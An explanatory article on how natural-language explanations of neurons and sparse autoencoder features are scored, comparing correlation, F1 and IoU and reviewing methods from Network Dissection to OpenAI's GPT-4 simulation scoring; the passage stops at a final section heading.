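# Evaluating natural-language explanations of neurons: correlation versus F1 scoring

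## What a neuron explanation claims and how it is scored

A neuron explanation is a short text, such as "days of the week", meant to describe which inputs make one unit of a neural network respond. Researchers write these texts, or have a language model write them, to learn what the parts of a network do, and they score each text against the unit's recorded behaviour. The same explanations can do well on one score and much worse on another. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL, and about 1,700 of the explanations reached a correlation score of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of those explanations as yes-or-no predictions of whether the neuron would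 be active. The explanations averaged only 0.56 on F1, whose maximum is also 1.

### Units, activations and explanations

A neuron is one of the simple components that make up the layers of a neural network, and its activation is the number it outputs on a given input. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron outputs one activation per token. In an image network, a neuron usually outputs a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture, which researchers can average into one number per image.

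Work on explaining neurons in language models mostly concerns those in the multilayer-perceptron layers, which process each token position separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, say these layers contain about two thirds of a model's parameters. They argue for studying single neurons there because each neuron's output goes through its own nonlinear function, which makes the neuron more likely to mean something by itself. Scoring methods do not require the unit to be a single neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count as a unit anything that turns the network's input into one number, including a weighted combination of many neurons.

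These explanations describe only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does to the model's output. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-4 work gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences, and "full stops" fits both cases equally well. This gap between what activates a neuron and what it does seems to be common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) interpreted learned units both by what activates them and by what changes in the model's output when someone alters them. Where both interpretations were reliable, they differed in meaning for 70.7% of the units. An input explanation can therefore score perfectly without showing how the unit affects the model's behaviour.

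### Two readings of the same text

The explanation "days of the week" needs a precise reading before it can be tested. On a strict reading, the unit is active on all and only the inputs that mention a day of the week. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that, for every input in the test set, the activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to the set of strings that the explanation describes. That set is infinite ("the year before 2002" belongs under "years between 2000 and 2003" as much as "2001" does), so a test can only use a finite sample of it. Its boundaries can also be unclear. Whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 depends on the speaker and the subject, so Huang and colleagues had to choose, and they included both.

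On a graded reading, the unit is more active when the input fits the explanation better. A unit that responds strongly to "Tuesday", weakly to "weekend" and not at all to "pizza" would suit this reading well, but on the strict reading its response to "weekend" counts as an error. Correlation scores test the graded reading because they compare the sizes of activations. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) also tests this reading, by giving a language model an explanation and two images and having it predict which image activates the unit more. This test doesn't require a definition of "active".

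Real networks contain both kinds of unit. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that activate approximately if and only if the current token is one particular word or word piece. It also describes "alphabet neurons", which activate most strongly on a single letter on its own and less strongly on tokens that begin with that letter. If a strict explanation of an alphabet neuron includes the second group, it ignores the difference in strength, and if it excludes that group, it leaves out tokens that activate the neuron.

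### Two lists and four choices

Almost every score, whichever reading it belongs to, compares two lists computed over the same n test inputs. The first list holds the unit's activations, a₁ to aₙ, and the second holds the concept labels, c₁ to cₙ, where each label is a judgement of whether the input fits the explanation. A label may be 0 or 1, the fraction of human raters who agree that the input fits, or a model's estimate on a scale from 0 to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 existing evaluation methods, which look quite different from each other, can all be written as functions of these two lists.

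What differs between them comes down to four choices:

- the metric, meaning the formula that turns the two lists into a score;
- the source of the labels, which may be an annotated dataset, human raters, a model acting as judge, or a generator that produces new inputs to fit the explanation;
- the granularity, meaning whether one entry in the lists stands for a token, a pixel or a whole input;
- the test inputs, which may be ordinary data, the unit's strongest-activating inputs, inputs made for the purpose, or some mixture.

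A recent evaluation in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates all four. Its metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating example gets a higher label than a randomly chosen inactive one. Two language models provide the labels, each judging the descriptions the other wrote. Each entry in the lists stands for one token, which the judge sees with up to 32 tokens before it. The test inputs for each unit are up to 50 activating examples, spread over weak and strong activations, and 50 random inactive ones. A harder version of the test takes its inactive examples from places where a similar unit is active. The test articles are separate from the articles used to write the descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend that separation in general, since otherwise an explanation can score well by fitting the examples it came from.

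A few methods don't follow this pattern. Some compare the explanation with a reference text that people wrote for the same unit, which assumes that each unit has one correct description. Others compare explanations with each other. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a judge receives one strongly activating passage and two descriptions, and picks the description that better accounts for the passage. The judge is prompted not to penalise a description for covering themes that the passage lacks. This is reasonable for neurons with several meanings, but it also prevents the judge from penalising descriptions that are too broad.

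### The metrics

Yes-or-no metrics need both lists in the form of zeros and ones. For the labels, rounding at 0.5 is usual. For the activations someone must set a binarisation threshold, the level above which the unit counts as active. Huang and colleagues set it at zero; Oikarinen and colleagues count a chosen top share of activations, such as the highest 5%. Every input then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

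| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Input fits the explanation | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Input does not fit | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four metrics follow from the counts in these cells.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation. A neuron found by Bills and colleagues shows how an explanation can score high on one and low on the other. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) later used this neuron to warn against overly broad explanations. In the research group EleutherAI's version of the example, a unit activates on the word "stop"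 after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, because it covers every activating case but also many others. The explanation "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses the cases after "won't". F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either.

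None of the four formulas includes true negatives. If a unit is active on one input in a thousand, true negatives make up nearly the whole dataset, so a metric that rewarded them would give an excellent score to an explanation that fits no input.

The Pearson correlation works on the lists as they stand, without a threshold. With ā and c̄ for the averages of the two lists,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² )

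The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points (cᵢ, aᵢ) lie on a rising straight line. It doesn't change if all the labels are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a constant, so a judge who labels every activation at half its true size still gets r = 1. Each input counts in proportion to how far its activation and its label lie from their averages, so inputs with very large activations weigh heavily, while in F1 a barely active input and a hugely active one count the same.

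### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the yes-or-no metrics with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imagined "pets" neuron is active on only the first three, so its activation list is [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. The label list is [1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0] for "dog", [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0] for "cat", [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0] for "pet" and [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] for "animal". The last column below adds F1 to their figures.

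| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because all three activating images show animals. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat. Of the three metrics in the original example, only IoU scores "pet" above all the other explanations.

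F1 singles it out too, and has to, because F1 is a function of IoU. Dividing the top and bottom of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) by TP + FP + FN gives

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

For "dog" that is 1.33 / 1.67, or 0.80. F1 rises steadily from 0 to 1 as IoU does, so the order of any two explanations is the same under both metrics. The values are not interchangeable, however, because an F1 of 0.67 and an IoU of 0.50 describe the same result. When scores are averaged over many units, the order can also differ between the metrics. Two explanations with IoUs of 1 and 0 average 0.50 on both metrics, while two with an IoU of 0.45 each average 0.45 on IoU and 0.62 on F1.

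The correlation score is 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because a list of six ones does not vary, so the formula divides zero by zero.

The example treats the neuron as either on or off. If its activation is instead 10 on each dog, 1 on the cat and 0 on the other animals, nothing in the table changes with the threshold at zero, and "pet" still beats "dog" on F1 by 1 to 0.80. But "dog" now has the higher correlation, by 0.997 to 0.76. Raising the threshold to 5 reverses the F1 ranking too, because the neuron then counts as active only on dogs, so "dog" gets 1 and "pet" gets 0.80. Neither metric is wrong, since "pet" better describes when the neuron is active at all (the strict reading) and "dog" better describes when it is strongly active (the graded reading).

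### When precision and recall change places

Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall". The formulas above treat the explanation as the prediction and the unit's activity as the truth, as do Huang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, EleutherAI and *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which checks a neuron's predicted firings against its real ones. One can just as well treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept. The concept labels are then the truth, so false positives become false negatives and precision becomes recall, and vice versa.

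In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues showed workers the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit, then asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. They called the share of fitting images the unit's precision. Under the formulas above, this is recall, because it is the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues also treat the neuron as a classifier of the concept. When they find low precision with high recall, they conclude that the neuron either has several unrelated meanings or represents something more general than the concept. Someone who instead uses the explanation to predict when the neuron activates would report the same finding as high precision with low recall, and would call the explanation too narrow. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) still uses the classifier naming,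 scoring each learned unit as a classifier of a known feature in synthetic data.

This confusion doesn't affect F1, IoU or the Pearson correlation, because swapping the two lists leaves them unchanged. It can affect AUROC and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on activating items and on non-activating items.

### Sparse autoencoder features and base rates

Many neurons have no short explanation. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and much recent work explains sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given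 token. Each position in that list is a feature, and the number there is the feature's activation. Gao and colleagues enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the k largest numbers and setting the rest to zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to a layer of 512 neurons in a small model and, by Anthropic's count, found more than 4,000 features. According to *DECODE* (2026), typical autoencoders now have between 16,384 and 262,144 features. That is too many to inspect by hand, so language models usually write the explanations and often judge them too.

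SAE features are rarely active by design, so their base rates are low. A base rate is the fraction of ordinary inputs on which a unit is active or a concept is present. In an autoencoder with 131,072 features, 128 of which are active on each token, the average feature is active on one token in 1,024. An explanation of such a feature might fit every activating token but also wrongly fit 1% of the others. In 102,400 tokens of ordinary text, it would fit 100 activating tokens and 1,023 inactive ones, for a precision of 0.09 and an F1 of 0.16. On a test set of 100 activating tokens and 100 random inactive ones, the same explanation would make about one mistake, and its F1 would be above 0.99.

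## Scoring before 2023 with labelled images and top-activating inputs

Scoring began with image networks because researchers already had large collections of labelled photographs, some labelled down to the pixel. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used such labels to test every unit of a network against every concept in a fixed list. The best-matching concept became the unit's explanation, and the quality of the match became the explanation's score.

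### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues combined five existing image datasets into one, called Broden. Its labels cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of them mark exactly which pixels show the concept, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The scoring took five steps:

1. They ran every image through the network and recorded the unit's grid of activations, called its activation map.
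2. They set the unit's binarisation threshold at the level that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every map.
3. They enlarged each map to the resolution of the labels and marked the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, they computed IoU over the dataset as a whole. They left out images with no label of the concept's kind, so an image that nobody had labelled for materials could not count against "wood".
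5. They gave the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and called the unit a detector if that IoU was above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank. That makes 0.04 adequate for comparing networks, which is what they used it for. It is a very weak test of whether a label describes its unit, because an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 2 × 0.04 / 1.04, or about 0.08.

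For example, if the dataset has a million pixels, the unit counts as active on 5,000 of them.

| Pixels showing the concept | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 385 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 25 (chance) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 130,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.07 |

The unit just qualifies as a detector with 385 overlapping pixels, although more than nine tenths of its active area lies outside the concept. That overlap is about 15 times what would be expected by chance. When the concept covers 130,000 pixels, the unit fails even though every active pixel shows the concept, because the fixed activation threshold leaves the unit inactive on most of the concept. No concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can reach an IoU of 0.04. A low IoU may therefore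 mean that the label is wrong, or only that the activation threshold is too high for such a common concept.

The cut-off is weak, but it still separates units from arbitrary directions. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later applied the method to image generators as well as classifiers. The method is limited mainly by its list of concepts. Bau and colleagues say that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden, however clear that concept is. The method also needs pixel labels, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that it mainly suits convolutional units, which produce a map of activations over the image.

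### Joining concepts into formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combined concepts from a fixed list using AND, OR and NOT. For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula reached 0.17 by including bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other courts, and excluding football fields and railings. The unit responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest label on the list. Adding a concept with OR can raise recall by covering more of the activating pixels, and excluding one with AND NOT can raise precision by removing pixels that fit the explanation but don't activate the unit.

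Mu and Andreas could not try every formula, so they used beam search. It starts with single concepts, keeps the ten with the highest IoU, combines each with further concepts, keeps the ten best again, and repeats this up to a maximum length. They left the threshold at 0.5%. Over the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, a gain of 68%. Those IoUs correspond to F1 scores of 0.11 and 0.18, so even the long formulas match their units poorly. Some gain was certain in advance, because a limit of ten still allows shorter formulas and the search picks formulas by the same IoU that it reports.

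Beam search may miss the formula with the highest IoU, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds it. The result still depends on the threshold, though. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object that these formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, and they search for a separate formula for each of several activation ranges.

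An explanation with a higher IoU is not always more readable. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful units had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". It responds to vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, and a reader would be unlikely to guess that from the formula alone.

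Mu and Andreas also tried the method on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Here the concepts were words and parts of speech, and a unit counted as active when its activation was above zero. One unit got an IoU of 0.586, far above typical scores in the image network, for a formula that is roughly "the first sentence contains a noun and the second lacks three particular words". They marked the unit's meaning as unclear. Nearly all sentences contain a noun, so the formula fits most of the data, and any unit that is active on most of the data would score well with it. In the image network every unit had the same base rate of 0.5%, so none could score well this way.

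### Human ratings of top-activating images

People can judge what a unit detects without pixel labels or a fixed list of concepts. Before Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues had workers judge each unit's 60 strongest image segments. A unit passed if more than 75% of its segments fit the theme, and about 60% of the units in each layer passed.

The share that fits is recall, so, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, the labels of inactive inputs do not affect it. False positives can come only from those inputs, so the score misses them all. (Workers did see three images with strongly negative scores, but only as an attention check: they had to mark them as misfits before they could submit.)

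A broad explanation can have perfect recall on a unit's top-activating images but a very low F1. For example, if a unit's 60 strongest images all show dogs, raters would accept "animal" for all 60, which gives a recall of 1. If the collection contains 5,000 images of animals and only those 60 images count as active, precision is 60 / 5,000, or 0.012, and F1 is 0.02.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a test that can catch such errors, using 8,220 images in which people had labelled every object. They measured their units' IoU and average precision (a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds) against these labels. Later researchers often used only the rating of top inputs, and in 2025 Oikarinen and colleagues still called this perhaps the most common way to evaluate explanations.

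Bau and colleagues used a coarser version to check Network Dissection. Raters saw a unit's 15 top images with the activating regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covered only units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description, 194 of 256 in the last convolutional layer. In that layer, raters accepted 71% of the Network Dissection labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the Network Dissection labels, because Broden had too few labels for simple colours and textures.

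The 71% acceptance rate is compatible with the F1 of 0.08 because the raters judged only a unit's 15 strongest images, while the IoU counted every pixel above the threshold and every labelled pixel on which the unit stayed inactive. Raters would accept the label "lamp" for a unit that responds only to one style of table lamp, but its IoU would be low because it does not respond to most lamps.

### MILAN and the search for a correct description

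Free descriptions are harder to score than labels because no dataset marks the pixels that show, for example, "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, the system that produced this description, and scored its output by comparing it with what people wrote about the same units.

They first collected the human texts. Workers looked at a unit's 15 strongest images, with the most activating regions highlighted, and summarised in one sentence what the regions showed. Three people described each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. MILAN learned from these texts to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for a set of images E, and p(d), the probability of that description for any unit at all. It then picks a description with a high value of

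log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours descriptions that people rarely use, which lowers the scores of vague ones. It doesn't measure whether the unit is inactive on other images that fit the description.

To test MILAN, its developers trained it on all but one of the networks and compared its descriptions of the remaining network's neurons with the human descriptions. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts. The last column below shows how closely the human descriptions agreed with each other.

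| Network and training images | Compositional explanations | Network Dissection | MILAN | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN's descriptions match human descriptions more closely than human descriptions match each other. This is probably because a model trained on many human descriptions learns to write typical ones, not because it understands the units better. A typical description is closer to most others than two individual descriptions are to each other. Consistent with this, MILAN's descriptions are shorter than the human ones, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5, and use about a fifth as many different words.

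Compositional explanations also score far below Network Dissection in the table, although Mu and Andreas had found that formulas match units better than single labels do. The settings differ, and MILAN's developers point out that their version of Network Dissection had a larger vocabulary. But a text comparison also penalises a formula full of ORs for reading nothing like an English sentence, whether or not the formula predicts the unit's activations.

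Oikarinen and colleagues object that many units have no single correct description, because they are polysemantic or respond to graphical patterns that have no name. The human descriptions support this, since three people described the same unit as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may fit the 15 images, and the comparison cannot show which would best predict the unit's response to a new image.

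Researchers nevertheless kept scoring descriptions against these texts. *DeViL* (2023), which presents another system for describing image features, reports average BERTScores of 0.382 for its own descriptions, 0.381 for a standard captioning system and 0.362 for MILAN. Differences of 0.02 or less are hard to interpret when people agree with each other only at around 0.2.

MILAN's developers call the comparison a sanity check and hold that the final test is whether descriptions help people do something. In one such test, they trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct label written in the corner, then tested it on images with random, usually wrong, labels there. Deleting 13 units whose descriptions mentioned text, words or letters raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, compared with less than one point when they chose units without using the descriptions. The descriptions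 evidently carried information about those units as a group, but the test doesn't score individual descriptions.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Top-activating inputs can also suggest a clear meaning that disappears on other data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the language model BERT with about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. Their units were the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence.

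The sentences that activate unit 221 most strongly differ between datasets. In the Quora set, they are questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they are about events and begin with a date, and in the novels, they are about characters handling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. An explanation based on the Quora sentences would have a recall of 1 on the top Quora inputs and 0 on the top inputs from the other two datasets.

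To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the units, but for only 14% of the random sets. The patterns in the top-activating sentences were therefore real, but they differed between datasets. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

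The annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the units. Looking at top sentences therefore did not distinguish units from mixtures, whereas Network Dissection's IoU had distinguished them sharply. This difference may be due to the networks as much as the tests, since BERT's sentence vector is a different kind of layer from the image layer that Bau and colleagues rotated.

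Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources, one of which is the choice of dataset. Each dataset covers a narrow range of English, distinct enough that a linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's vectors. A unit's top sentences therefore come from a different region of BERT's space in each dataset.

Another source of the illusion is looking only at the top-activating sentences. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often share a topic, even if that topic doesn't become more common along the direction as a whole. Unusual sentences made this worse, as the most atypical 1% of Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations in that dataset. But they were not the whole cause, because the illusion remained even after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most atypical 10%.

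The third source is the annotators, who sometimes saw patterns that others did not. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the full range of activations to find some directions that did have a stable meaning. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with practically none by chance.

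## Simulated activations and correlation scores in 2023

Bolukbasi and colleagues could follow a word across a unit's whole activation range because a program can count words. Free-text explanations are harder to check because someone has to judge every passage, which people cannot do for hundreds of thousands of units. In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL and then, from the explanation alone, estimate the neuron's activation on every token of further text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

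### Writing the explanation

The OpenAI team first looked for text that activates each neuron. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) reports that the team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives the number of excerpts as 50,000. For each neuron, the team took the five excerpts with the highest activations on any single token. They used top excerpts because these led to better explanations than random ones.

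The prompt gave GPT-4 each excerpt with one token per line, followed by the neuron's activation on that token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. It also included a few solved examples for other neurons. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

The list format is long and hard to read, so Lee and colleagues tried showing the plain text followed by its most active tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. When GPT-4 wrote them, the format made no significant difference, so an awkward prompt is probably not the main reason for GPT-4's low scores.

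### Simulating the neuron

The simulator is also GPT-4, but it is given only the neuron's explanation and the test text, not the neuron's activations. The prompt starts with instructions that each neuron looks for one particular thing in a short document and that most activations will be 0. Examples of other neurons follow, each with an explanation and a list of activations. The prompt ends with the new explanation and the tokens of the test excerpt, with "unknown" in place of every activation.

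At each "unknown", the program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible entries there. In the solved examples, the activations start as "unknown" and switch to numbers partway through, which should lead the model to give numbers some probability on every line. The program can therefore collect estimates for the whole excerpt in one pass, without the simulator writing them out, rather than running the model once per token.

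To turn the probabilities into an activation, the program looks at the 15 likeliest continuations and keeps those that are whole numbers from 0 to 10. It rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and computes the expected value. For example, the model might give a probability of 0.45 to "unknown", 0.33 to 0, 0.11 to 8 and 0.11 to 9. Leaving out "unknown", the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the simulated activation is

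0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4

The most likely single number here is 0, but using it as the prediction would discard the 40% probability the model assigns to the neuron being strongly active. A simulator with uncertain predictions could easily predict 0 everywhere. The expected value reflects that uncertainty by giving an intermediate prediction.

### Pooling and calibration

The program puts the tokens of all the test excerpts into one list and computes a single Pearson correlation, rather than computing one for each excerpt and averaging them. An excerpt on which the neuron's activation is always zero has no correlation of its own, but it still counts in the pooled list, because any activation the simulator predicts there lowers the score.

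A made-up neuron for days of the week shows how the calculation works on one short sentence.

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | 0 | 0 |
| close | 0 | 0 |
| early | 0 | 1 |
| every | 2 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 9 |

The correlation is 0.95. The simulator greatly overestimates the activation on "every" and slightly overestimates it on "early", but its peak is on the right token.

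Simulated activations run from 0 to 10 whatever the neuron's own scale is, so Bills and colleagues added a calibration step that fits a straight line from simulated to real activations. In the example, the best line is 0.84 × simulated − 0.52, which changes the prediction for "Tuesday" from 9 to about 7.0 but leaves the correlation at 0.95. If every simulated value s becomes αs + β, the average becomes αs̄ + β, so each value's distance from the average becomes α(s − s̄), which doesn't depend on β. If α is positive, it cancels from the numerator and denominator of the correlation formula. Chen (2026) states in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that calibration therefore leaves the score unchanged as long as the fitted slope is positive. A negative slope would reverse the score's sign.

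Calibration does affect scores that depend on the size of the errors. In the example, it raises R², the share of the variance in the real activations that the predictions account for, from 0.77 to 0.91. OpenAI's program also reports R² but uses the correlation as the main score.

Only linear rescaling is sure to leave the correlation unchanged. Squaring the simulated activations in the table keeps them in the same order but raises the correlation from 0.95 to 0.998, because the real activations happen to have one dominant peak and squaring makes the simulated peak stand out more.

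### Top-and-random sampling

The test set for each neuron contained ten excerpts: five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. GPT-4 had not seen the top five when it wrote the explanation. At 64 tokens each, the ten excerpts gave 640 pairs of real and simulated activations.

The OpenAI team didn't rely on random text alone, although it seems the more natural test because it is what the network normally processes. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons, and the more practical one is that neurons are rarely active. If a neuron responds to one token in 1,000, and the responses fall independently, there is a 53% chance that ten random excerpts contain no responses. The correlation then depends on tiny fluctuations around zero, or is undefined if the activations don't vary at all. Getting ten active tokens would take about 156 excerpts on average, and the simulator would have to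 process that many for each of 307,200 neurons. Using five top excerpts guarantees some strong activations with little computation.

The other reason is polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated things. No short explanation will predict such a neuron well on random text, however good the explanation method is. The OpenAI team still wanted to know whether the method would work on units with single meanings, if researchers one day found them. The excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly often share one theme, so scoring on them is closer to scoring a unit with a single meaning.

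An explanation that covers only one of a neuron's four meanings can score well if that meaning accounts for the top-activating excerpts, because five random excerpts will seldom contain the other three meanings. In its summary, OpenAI claims only that an explanation scoring 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, not most of its activity.

The random excerpts are there to catch explanations that are too broad. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) included them for this reason in a later version of the pipeline, built at the research organisation Transluce and described in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. A good description should lead the simulator to predict high activations on the top excerpts and low ones on the random excerpts. The Transluce version used 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones, a smaller share of random excerpts than in the original pipeline. EleutherAI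 considers simulation scoring biased towards recall even with random excerpts included.

Bills and colleagues also scored explanations on random excerpts alone. These scores were quite low and fell further in deeper layers, and Atkinson and Feucht call the top-and-random results more encouraging. Explanations of a few neurons scored well even on random text. OpenAI's code repository links to a list of these neurons, described as possibly monosemantic, meaning that they respond to only one thing. That is a reasonable guess, because an explanation can score well on random text only if it covers most of what activates the neuron there.

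### How the explanations scored

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, and OpenAI published an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly. The average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147. Chen later sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's files and found an average of 0.160. A rule that doesn't use the explanation could score higher. At a correlation of 0.16, the best linear prediction from the simulated activations accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the real ones.

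About 1,700 explanations, or about 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to explaining 64% of the variance in activations on the test excerpts. Huang and colleagues sampled from these explanations for their F1 tests. OpenAI notes that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 did not understand many interesting neurons.

Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons lie mostly in the early layers, and average scores fall with depth. Scores also drop sharply when the network under study is larger. OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain. Early neurons often respond to particular tokens, which are easy to put into words. To see how far this accounts for the scores, Bills and colleagues compared their explanations with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for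 each token and predicts that average wherever the token occurs. An explanation's score is evidence that it captures something about context only if it scores higher than the table. The comparison also helped the team find neurons with more complex behaviour, such as some that respond to similes.

Low scores could mean that the neurons have no short explanation, or that GPT-4 is bad at finding or using one. An experiment relevant to this question used directions, whose activations are weighted sums of the activations of many neurons. The team started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, and then held the simulated activations fixed while adjusting the weights to increase the correlation. They repeated this with a new explanation each time.

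The directions reached an average score of 0.718, higher than roughly 98.5% of the neurons. Some of that gain comes from the procedure itself, which adjusts both the direction and its explanation to fit each other. But the result shows that GPT-4 can explain and simulate a unit well when the unit suits a short description, so the neurons' lower scores are at least partly due to the neurons being hard to describe briefly.

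Scores rose when GPT-4 was asked to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. They also rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations.

Contractors also wrote explanations, which OpenAI reports were better than GPT-4's. In 2024, Choi and colleagues found the opposite on this kind of score. For neurons in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their automated descriptions averaged 0.61, while descriptions by people averaged 0.55. However, they had picked each automated description from 25 candidates by its simulation score, which probably explains some of the difference.

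### Checking the score against people and against the network

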